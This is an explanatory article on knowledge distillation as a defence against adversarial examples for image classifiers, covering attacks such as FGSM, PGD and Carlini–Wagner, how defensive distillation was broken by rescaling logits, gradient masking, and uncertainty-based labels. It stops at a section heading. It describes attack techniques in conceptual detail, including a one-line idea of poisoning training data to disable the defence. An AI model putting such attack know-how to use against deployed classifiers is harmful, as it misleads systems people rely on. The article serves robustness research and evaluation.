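# Distilling knowledge and uncertainty between models for robustness to adversarial inputs

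## The basic terms of distillation, adversarial examples and uncertainty

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that needs less computation than a large one and performs nearly as well. Since 2015 researchers have also tried to use it to train classifiers that resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Classifiers that score well on ordinary inputs often fail on these. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) proposed that the student learn the teacher's measured uncertainty along with its predictions, and suggested that the idea might serve other tasks in adversarial environments. The question is whether learning this uncertainty makes the student harder to fool.

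### Logits, temperature and soft labels

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the last layer of the network, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, write the softmax with an extra parameter T, the temperature:

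$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class i, $q_i$ is its probability, and T is normally 1. A higher T shrinks the gaps between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the probabilities are closer to uniform.

Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a BMW and computes the (invented) logits in this table.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
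|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 12 | 0.9997 | 0.472 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.316 |
| Carrot | −4 | 0.0000001 | 0.212 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so the predicted class does not change. At T = 1 the garbage truck is about 3,000 times as probable as the carrot, which is information about what BMWs look like, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they would have almost no effect on a student's training. At T = 20 they are large enough to affect it.

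Training also requires a measure of the distance between a label and the student's output, usually cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where p is the label and q the output. For a hard label, which puts all its probability on one class, cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave to that class. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, is the cross-entropy minus the label's entropy, and is zero when the two distributions match. With a fixed teacher, the label's entropy is constant, so minimising either quantity minimises the other.

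Two students can have the same loss under a hard label but different losses under a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. Suppose one student outputs 0.5 for BMW, 0.4 for garbage truck and 0.1 for carrot, and another outputs 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the same classes. Under the hard label "BMW", both have a cross-entropy of 0.69. Under the soft label from the T = 20 column, the first has a cross-entropy of 1.10 and the second 1.25, so training corrects the second student more strongly for giving more probability to carrot.

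Distillation in the form that Hinton and colleagues describe goes as follows. Train the teacher. Run each training input through it at a high temperature and keep the resulting soft labels. Train the student to match them at the same temperature, then deploy the student at T = 1. Where the true labels are available, a second loss term helps:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{CE}(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q^{(1)})$$

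CE is cross-entropy, y is the true class, and the superscripts give the temperature. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight λ on the true labels. The gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. When T is very high, the first term amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly (after centring them on zero).

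Their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gives some idea of how much knowledge passes from teacher to student. A large teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on hard labels alone, without regularisation, made 146 errors, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted one number, the bias of the output for 3, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

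The student need not be smaller than its teacher. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student of equal capacity can match or beat the teacher. It also notes that label smoothing, the common practice of moving a little probability from the true class to all the others, is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that gives every class the same probability on every input. Label smoothing is therefore a useful control, because any benefit it produces alone did not come from anything a teacher learned.

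### Adversarial examples and threat models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda by an amount equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, which made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, label it a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the picture. Goodfellow et al. attribute the error to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If an attacker moves each of n input values by ε in the worst direction, and the weights have average size m, a linear unit's output shifts by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each, which is hard to notice by eye, changes the output by about 96m.

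Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.7. Changing one value from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. An attacker with an L∞ limit can therefore change every pixel slightly but none by much, while an L2 limit allows a few large changes. Some attacks instead use L0, the number of changed values. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, none of these norms faithfully measures what people see.

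A threat model specifies the norm, the budget ε and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or has even less access. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a cheque with perturbed digits, which a network reads as a larger amount than the one written.

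Hiding a model's internals from attackers gives it only limited protection, because an adversarial example that fools one network often fools another that learned the same task. This is called transfer. An attacker can train a surrogate model, use full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and submit them to the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples. Examples built on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and examples built on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

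Evaluators can also use transfer to check a defence. A white-box attacker knows strictly more than a black-box one, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage. If they do less, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradients that attacks use but doesn't fix the model's errors. For the same reason, evaluators ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

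### The main attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, alters an input $x$ in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $x$ and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

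*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which measures perturbation size by L0, the number of pixels changed. The attack estimates how much changing each pixel would push the output towards the target class, changes the most effective ones, and repeats until the model predicts that class or the number of changed pixels passes a limit.

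Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps. It usually starts from a random point in the allowed region around the original input, and after each step it projects the result back into that region.

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change δ that makes a model predict a chosen target class. Their attack minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where f is a function of the logits that is zero or negative exactly when the target class has the largest logit. The parameter κ sets the margin by which the target logit must exceed the others. They used high-margin examples to test whether attacks transfer from an undefended model to a defended one.

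AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a fixed set of four attacks. It contains two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein built it because plain PGD can fail for numerical reasons. When a network puts a probability of almost exactly 1 on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. They showed this on one published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD was ineffective against the original network, but dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack far more successful. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions therefore uses a loss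 that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For all but one model, AutoAttack or a version that needs slightly more compute found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it. AutoAttack has nevertheless become the common way to compare defences. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and it covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on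 AutoAttack. Croce and Hein claim only that it should be the minimal test for any new defence. Its four attacks are the same for every model, so a defence that withstands them has not faced an adaptive attack.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

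$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation δ within the allowed set S that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. With seven PGD steps, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

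Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8 (out of 255). The same wide architecture trained only on natural images reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the robust network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on them. As expected, white-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones. Under seven-step PGD, accuracy was 50.0% for white-box attacks and 64.2% for attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network.

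Robustness from adversarial training depends a good deal on the quality of the inner attack, and also on the size of the network. Networks that trained against FGSM with large perturbations learned to handle the narrow set of examples FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks that trained against PGD sometimes collapsed into predicting one class for every input, although they could learn the ordinary task well. Distillation is appealing here because a small model that cannot learn robustness from labels might still learn it from a large robust teacher.

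### Kinds of uncertainty

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is predictive entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, which is higher when the output probabilities $q_i$ are more evenly spread. For three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equal. The BMW photograph above has a predictive entropy of 0.003 at T = 1 and 1.05 at T = 20, although the photograph and the network are the same. A soft label can therefore look very uncertain just because an engineer chose a high temperature.

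Predictive entropy also combines two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* are important to distinguish. Data uncertainty (aleatoric) comes from ambiguity in the input. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, a network should split its probability between the two even after seeing a million more digits. Knowledge uncertainty (epistemic) comes from what the model has not learned. Several digit classifiers that agree on every real digit may give different answers for the letter H, because nothing in their training determined how to classify it. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes knowledge uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which more training data would reduce.

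The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always firm. A sharper scan might show that an ambiguous digit was a 4, in which case the uncertainty was reducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that reducibility depends on what one counts as knowledge. For a classifier with a fixed input format, the distinction works well enough.

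Measuring knowledge uncertainty seems to require many trained networks, which takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less. Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them, and engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, which considers a range of plausible models instead of just one. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network several times, and treats each output as the prediction of a slightly different model.

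Suppose ten passes on the smudged digit each return 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9", while on the letter H, five passes return nearly 1 for "4" and the other five nearly 1 for "9". Both inputs have the same average prediction and therefore the same predictive entropy, about 0.69. They differ only in the spread between passes, and a student trained on the averages alone gets no information about that spread.

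Knowledge uncertainty is the kind that looks promising as a defence. Papernot and McDaniel wanted a student that is uncertain about inputs far from its training data, hoping that these would include adversarial examples. However, Papernot and colleagues had noted in 2015 that an adversarial example need not lie outside the region of natural data. The FGSM examples above also drew wrong answers at 97.6% average confidence, so the network's own predictive entropy would have flagged few of them. Adversarial examples also transfer, so separately trained networks often fail on the same altered input, and where they choose the same wrong class, there is little disagreement to measure.

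## Training on soft labels as a defence, and why it failed

Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in 2015 as a way to make an existing classifier harder to fool without changing its design. Early tests were very encouraging, but in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the attacks in those tests had failed for numerical reasons, and that better attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The method gives almost no protection against an attacker who takes it into account, and Papernot and McDaniel themselves wrote in 2017 that attackers can evade it.

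### The method and the case for it

The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the training inputs through this network at the same T and keep the output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on those soft labels, again at T.
4. Discard the first network and deploy the second at T = 1.

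The student is as large as its teacher because the aim is to resist attacks, not to compress the network. Training takes about twice as long, but the deployed network runs as fast as before.

Papernot and colleagues gave two arguments for the method. One concerns the Jacobian, which lists how fast each output probability changes with each input value. If those rates are small, they reasoned, an attacker must change the input more to change the prediction. For a softmax at temperature T, the rate for class i and input value j is

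$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

where F are the probabilities and z the logits. The factor 1/T falls as T rises, and they concluded that a higher temperature shrinks every entry "for fixed values of the logits". They also had to explain why this would still help after the return to T = 1. Their answer was an intuition: changing the temperature leaves the weights alone, so the lower sensitivity stays encoded in them. They added that this needed further formal analysis.

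The other argument is that soft labels prevent overconfident fitting. Suppose someone writes a 7 so badly that it looks like a 1. A hard label pushes the network towards complete confidence in "7", while a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" teaches it that the two digits have similar shapes. Papernot and colleagues expected the student to fit individual examples less tightly and so to behave more smoothly around them. But they also noted that ideal training would just reproduce the teacher. They attributed the improvement they observed to imperfect training, which doesn't explain why the imperfections should favour robustness.

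### The early results

They tested the method with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, for some of the temperatures they tried.

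| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| Distillation at T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Distillation at T = 20 barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

They also estimated how many input values an attacker must change to reach the easiest wrong class. On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to about 14%, or roughly 110 of the 784. That is just under the 112-pixel cap on the attack, so the average probably reflects the cap more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

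As a control, Papernot and colleagues trained the MNIST network with label smoothing, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as evidence that distillation protects a network by passing on the relative probabilities of the classes, which smoothed labels lack. But the protection may have come from raising the temperature. In the table, distillation at T = 1, which also passes on relative probabilities, gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, and protection appeared only as the temperature rose.

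*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) repeated the MNIST test with FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly. At ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images against the ordinary network, but on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100. The defence had now appeared to withstand two quite different attacks, but both depend on gradients, and the original experiments had already given reason to distrust those. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues interpreted this as smoothness, but they were computing in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero.

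### Why the gradients vanished

Training at a higher temperature tends to produce larger logits. During training, the logits are divided by T before the softmax, and the loss is low only if the resulting probabilities match the labels. A network trained at T = 100 can therefore get the same loss as an ordinary one if its logits are 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The average norm of the logits was 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

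The problem begins at step 4. Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than its nearest rival. The rival then has e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, times the probability of the correct class, which is small but still leaves a gradient that an attack can use. In a network distilled at T = 100, the gap grows to about 500. The softmax divides it back to 5 at T = 100, but at T = 1 the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which the computer stores as zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. Croce and Hein later found the same numerical failure with PGD.

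We can test the Jacobian argument on the same example. Suppose a network has two classes, so that only the gap between the logits matters, and this gap grows by 1 for each unit of change in some input value. The table shows how fast the probability changes per unit of input where the gap is 5 and at the decision boundary, where it is 0. It assumes that training at T = 100 makes the logits exactly 100 times larger.

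| Network | Where the ordinary gap is 5 | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T = 1 | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary, with T raised to 100 afterwards | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Trained at T = 100, run at T = 100 | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| Trained at T = 100, run at T = 1 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | 25 |

The Jacobian argument applies to an ordinary network whose T is raised after training, which lowers both rates. Even then, the rate does not fall everywhere. Where the ordinary network's logit gap is 10, raising T from 1 to 100 increases the rate from 0.00005 to 0.0025. Training at T = 100 cancels the reduction, because the logits grow by the same factor that the softmax divides them by. The deployed network, run at T = 1, is flat almost everywhere but 100 times as steep as an ordinary one at the boundary.

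Returning the temperature to T = 1 after training can't move the decision boundary, because temperature never changes the predicted class. An adversarial example at one temperature therefore also works at the other. Lowering the temperature only removes the gradients an attacker would use to find such examples.

The argument about overconfidence is also weak. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the test set, counting errors as zero, and got 81.06% for distillation at T = 20. The same network's accuracy was 81.39%, so it was about 99.6% confident on the images it classified correctly. They regarded higher confidence as a benefit, but inflated logits would also be expected to produce it, and it is far from the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the badly written 7.

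The soft labels may not have been very soft. Ordinary distillation trains the teacher at T = 1 and then raises the temperature to flatten its outputs. In defensive distillation the teacher trains at the raised temperature, so it can compensate by inflating its logits. Dividing Carlini and Wagner's logit figure of 482 by the temperature of 100 gives 4.8, close to the ordinary network's 5.8. In their replication, at least, the student seems to have matched labels about as sharp as an ordinary network's outputs.

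### The attacks that broke it

JSMA comes in two versions, and distillation stops them for different reasons. The version Papernot and colleagues had used takes gradients of the output probabilities, which vanish as described above. The other version takes gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it gives changes in all logits equal weight. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack skips that pixel, even though the least likely class would still have a probability of practically zero. The larger logits of a distilled network make such mistakes more common.

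Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack with small changes. They took gradients of the probabilities, but divided the logits by T first so that the gradients no longer vanished. They also replaced JSMA's rule for scoring pairs of pixels with a simpler one for single pixels. Since the probabilities sum to 1, their rule amounts to picking the pixel that most raises the probability of the target class. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the new attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so this doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but there was no sign that it gave any protection.

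Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner published three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, one for each of the norms L0, L2 and L∞. All three succeeded on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average size of the perturbation needed to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

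| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST and a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ perturbations had to be nearly twice as large. Both were still tiny, and the L∞ size of 0.023, about 6/255, is below the 8/255 budget that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. For the easiest wrong class on MNIST, the L0 attack needed to change 10 pixels on average, compared with an original estimate of about 110.

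They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. If higher temperatures made networks more robust, that distance should have grown with temperature.

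Dividing the logits by T restores the gradients for FGSM too, but FGSM still fails when an attacker runs it directly on a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This failure hardly helps the defender, because their own attack succeeds under the same L∞ norm, and FGSM itself works if the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who sees only the labels that a distilled MNIST network assigns, uses them to train a substitute network without distillation, and runs FGSM on the substitute. The resulting examples fooled the distilled network whether its temperature was 5, 10 or 100. Carlini and Wagner got a similar result without querying the target. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and at a margin of κ = 40 all of them transferred to the distilled one.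 Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

An attacker can also succeed without gradients or a substitute model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. They report that it breaks defensive distillation. This fits the explanation above, because the temperature does not change the predicted class.

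By 2017 Papernot and McDaniel had accepted that the defence hid gradients without reducing the model's errors, and they tried to repair it by adding measured uncertainty to the labels. The survey *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) still called defensive distillation a "potent" defence. The evidence above does not support that, at least against attackers who adapt.

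### Gradient masking and what counts as a fair test

Defensive distillation was one of the first clear cases of gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found a similar pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples with a small budget of ε = 0.15. FGSM at ε = 0.4 fooled such a network 43.29% of the time when the attacker ran it directly on the network, and 71.25% of the time when the attacker had less information and ran it on a substitute. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3, the order reversed, with 29.56% for the direct attack and 10.30% for the substitute. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded more generally that a defence can't stop transfer attacks if it interferes with the attacker's search but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

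A successful transfer attack exposes a real error in the defended model, but a failed one doesn't show that the defence works, because the substitute may just have been too different from the target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't usually disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

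Evaluators can also look for symptoms of masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
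- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

Defensive distillation shows the second symptom, since FGSM succeeds when it uses a substitute model's gradients but fails when it uses the distilled model's own. The original experiments could not have revealed the third symptom, because JSMA always stopped at 112 changed values.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking gradients so that attackers could not use them directly. In some, a component had no derivative, so the team replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Others added randomness, which the team averaged out over many samples. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and it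 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

The list is more useful for identifying gradient masking than for ruling it out. Athalye and colleagues warned that it might not cover every case, but according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers came to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues argue that it can't be conclusive, since some defences mask gradients without showing the five symptoms.

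Papernot and colleagues considered adaptive attacks in 2015. They wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could exploit it, and that existing attacks were approximately optimal whatever the target. Within about a year, dividing the logits by T was enough to break the defence. Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to find out why an attack fails on their defence, since the reason may be superficial, and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack to succeed.

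Researchers followed part of this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were evaluated with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from major conferences and circumvented every one without new techniques, although the developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or had maximised a loss that could be high even when the attack failed.

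Two of the thirteen defences closely resemble defensive distillation. One passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the operation broke the defence. The other, k-Winners-Take-All, used an activation function whose output jumps when the input changes slightly, so that gradients would be useless. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust.

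Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. They did not choose defences for being easy to break, and the teams behind twelve of them acknowledged that the attacks worked (the remaining team did not reply). Tramèr and colleagues do not dismiss the underlying ideas, and some versions may improve robustness. A defender who claims that one does needs a strong adaptive evaluation, which no automated set of attacks can provide.

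## Adding measured uncertainty to the training labels

In May 2017, less than a year after Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, Papernot and McDaniel published an extended version that drops the high temperature. Instead, the defender measures how much the teacher's logits vary when dropout switches off random units, and converts that variation into a probability for an extra outlier class, meaning that the input belongs to none of the real classes. A student trained this way can reject an unusual input instead of assigning it to a real class.

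On MNIST the student rejected many adversarial examples and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It's hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the experiments used one easy dataset and attacks available in 2017. A few months later, a closely related defence failed completely against an attack that took the outlier class into account.

### How the labels are made

The defender first trains the teacher in the ordinary way, on hard labels and with dropout. Then the defender leaves dropout on and runs every training input x through the teacher N times. Each pass m gives a slightly different vector of logits $z^{(m)}(x)$. The next step is to average these vectors, measure the variance of each logit around its average, and add up the variances over all classes j:

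$$\bar z(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} z^{(m)}(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\left(z^{(m)}_j(x)-\bar z_j(x)\right)^2$$

Suppose two passes on a smudged digit give the logits (6, 4, 0) and (4, 6, 0). The average is (5, 5, 0), the first two logits each have a variance of 1, the third has none, and σ is 2. (The letter σ usually denotes a standard deviation, but here it is a variance.)

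The new label k(x) has one entry for each real class and one for the outlier class. Where y is the true class and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest variance of any training input, the entries are

$$k_y(x) = 1-\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

and zero for every other class. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much probability can move to the outlier class. With α = 0.9, the labels look like this:

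| Variance as a share of the maximum | True class | Outlier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 55.6% (5/9) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A training digit with 60% of the maximum variance gets a label of 0.46 for its own class and 0.54 for the outlier class. If the student learns such labels exactly, it rejects this digit, even though the digit is genuine and the defender knows its class. Such a student rejects every training digit whose variance exceeds 5/9 of the maximum.

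The student then trains on these labels with cross-entropy, plus a penalty described below. Both networks use T = 1 in training and deployment. This avoids the inflated logits of the original method, but does not rule out gradient masking from other causes.

The teacher's N passes per input are needed only before the student's training starts. With N = 100 and the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, that makes six million passes. After training, the student needs only one pass per input, because it has learned to predict the uncertainty that the defender measured in the teacher. This is much of the appeal of distilling uncertainty rather than running Monte Carlo dropout on every new input.

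This procedure uses no adversarial examples. The student learns to reject inputs by training on genuine digits that the teacher was uncertain about. The defence works only if adversarial examples share whatever features the student uses to recognise those digits, and the training does not ensure that they do.

### What the student learns about the uncertainty

The label contains much less information than the N passes that went into it, because the student receives only one number about each input from the teacher. The badly written 7 from earlier had a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The extended method might give it 0.46 for "7", 0.54 for the outlier class and nothing for "1". A 7 that looked like a 2 would get the same label if its variance were the same. The label therefore loses all the information about similarity between wrong classes, which Hinton and colleagues thought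 was the most useful part of a teacher's output.

That number can also be misleading, because adding the same amount to every logit on one pass changes no probability but can change σ. Suppose the logits on two passes are (10, 2, 0) and (14, 6, 4). The two passes give identical probabilities, but each logit has a variance of 4, and σ is 12. The smudged digit above had a σ of only 2, even though its passes gave their highest probability to different classes. The formula would therefore treat the input on which the passes agree as six times as uncertain as the smudged digit.

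Scale causes a similar problem. If dropout with rate p acts on the last hidden layer, with activations $h_i$ and weights $w_i$, the variance of a logit is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

Doubling every activation doubles the average logits, which makes the network more confident, but it also quadruples the variance. A bold, clear digit that produces large activations could therefore get a higher σ than a faint one. Experiments would have to show whether this happens often on MNIST. Measuring disagreement between the output probabilities instead of the logits would avoid both problems.

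Dividing by the maximum makes every label depend on the single most extreme training input. Suppose the largest variance is 10 and a certain digit has a variance of 6, which gives it an outlier probability of 0.54. Adding one corrupted scan with a variance of 100 reduces that probability to 0.054, and reduces the probabilities of all the other original inputs tenfold too. The corrupted scan is then the only input the student is supposed to reject. An attacker who could add one such image to the training data might disable most of the defence. Dividing by a high percentile and capping the ratio at 1 looks like an easy fix.

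The formula measures uncertainty relative to the rest of the training set, so the most uncertain training input always gets the full α on the outlier class, no matter how clean the data are. A variance that is high in one dataset may also be low in another.

### The choice of α and N

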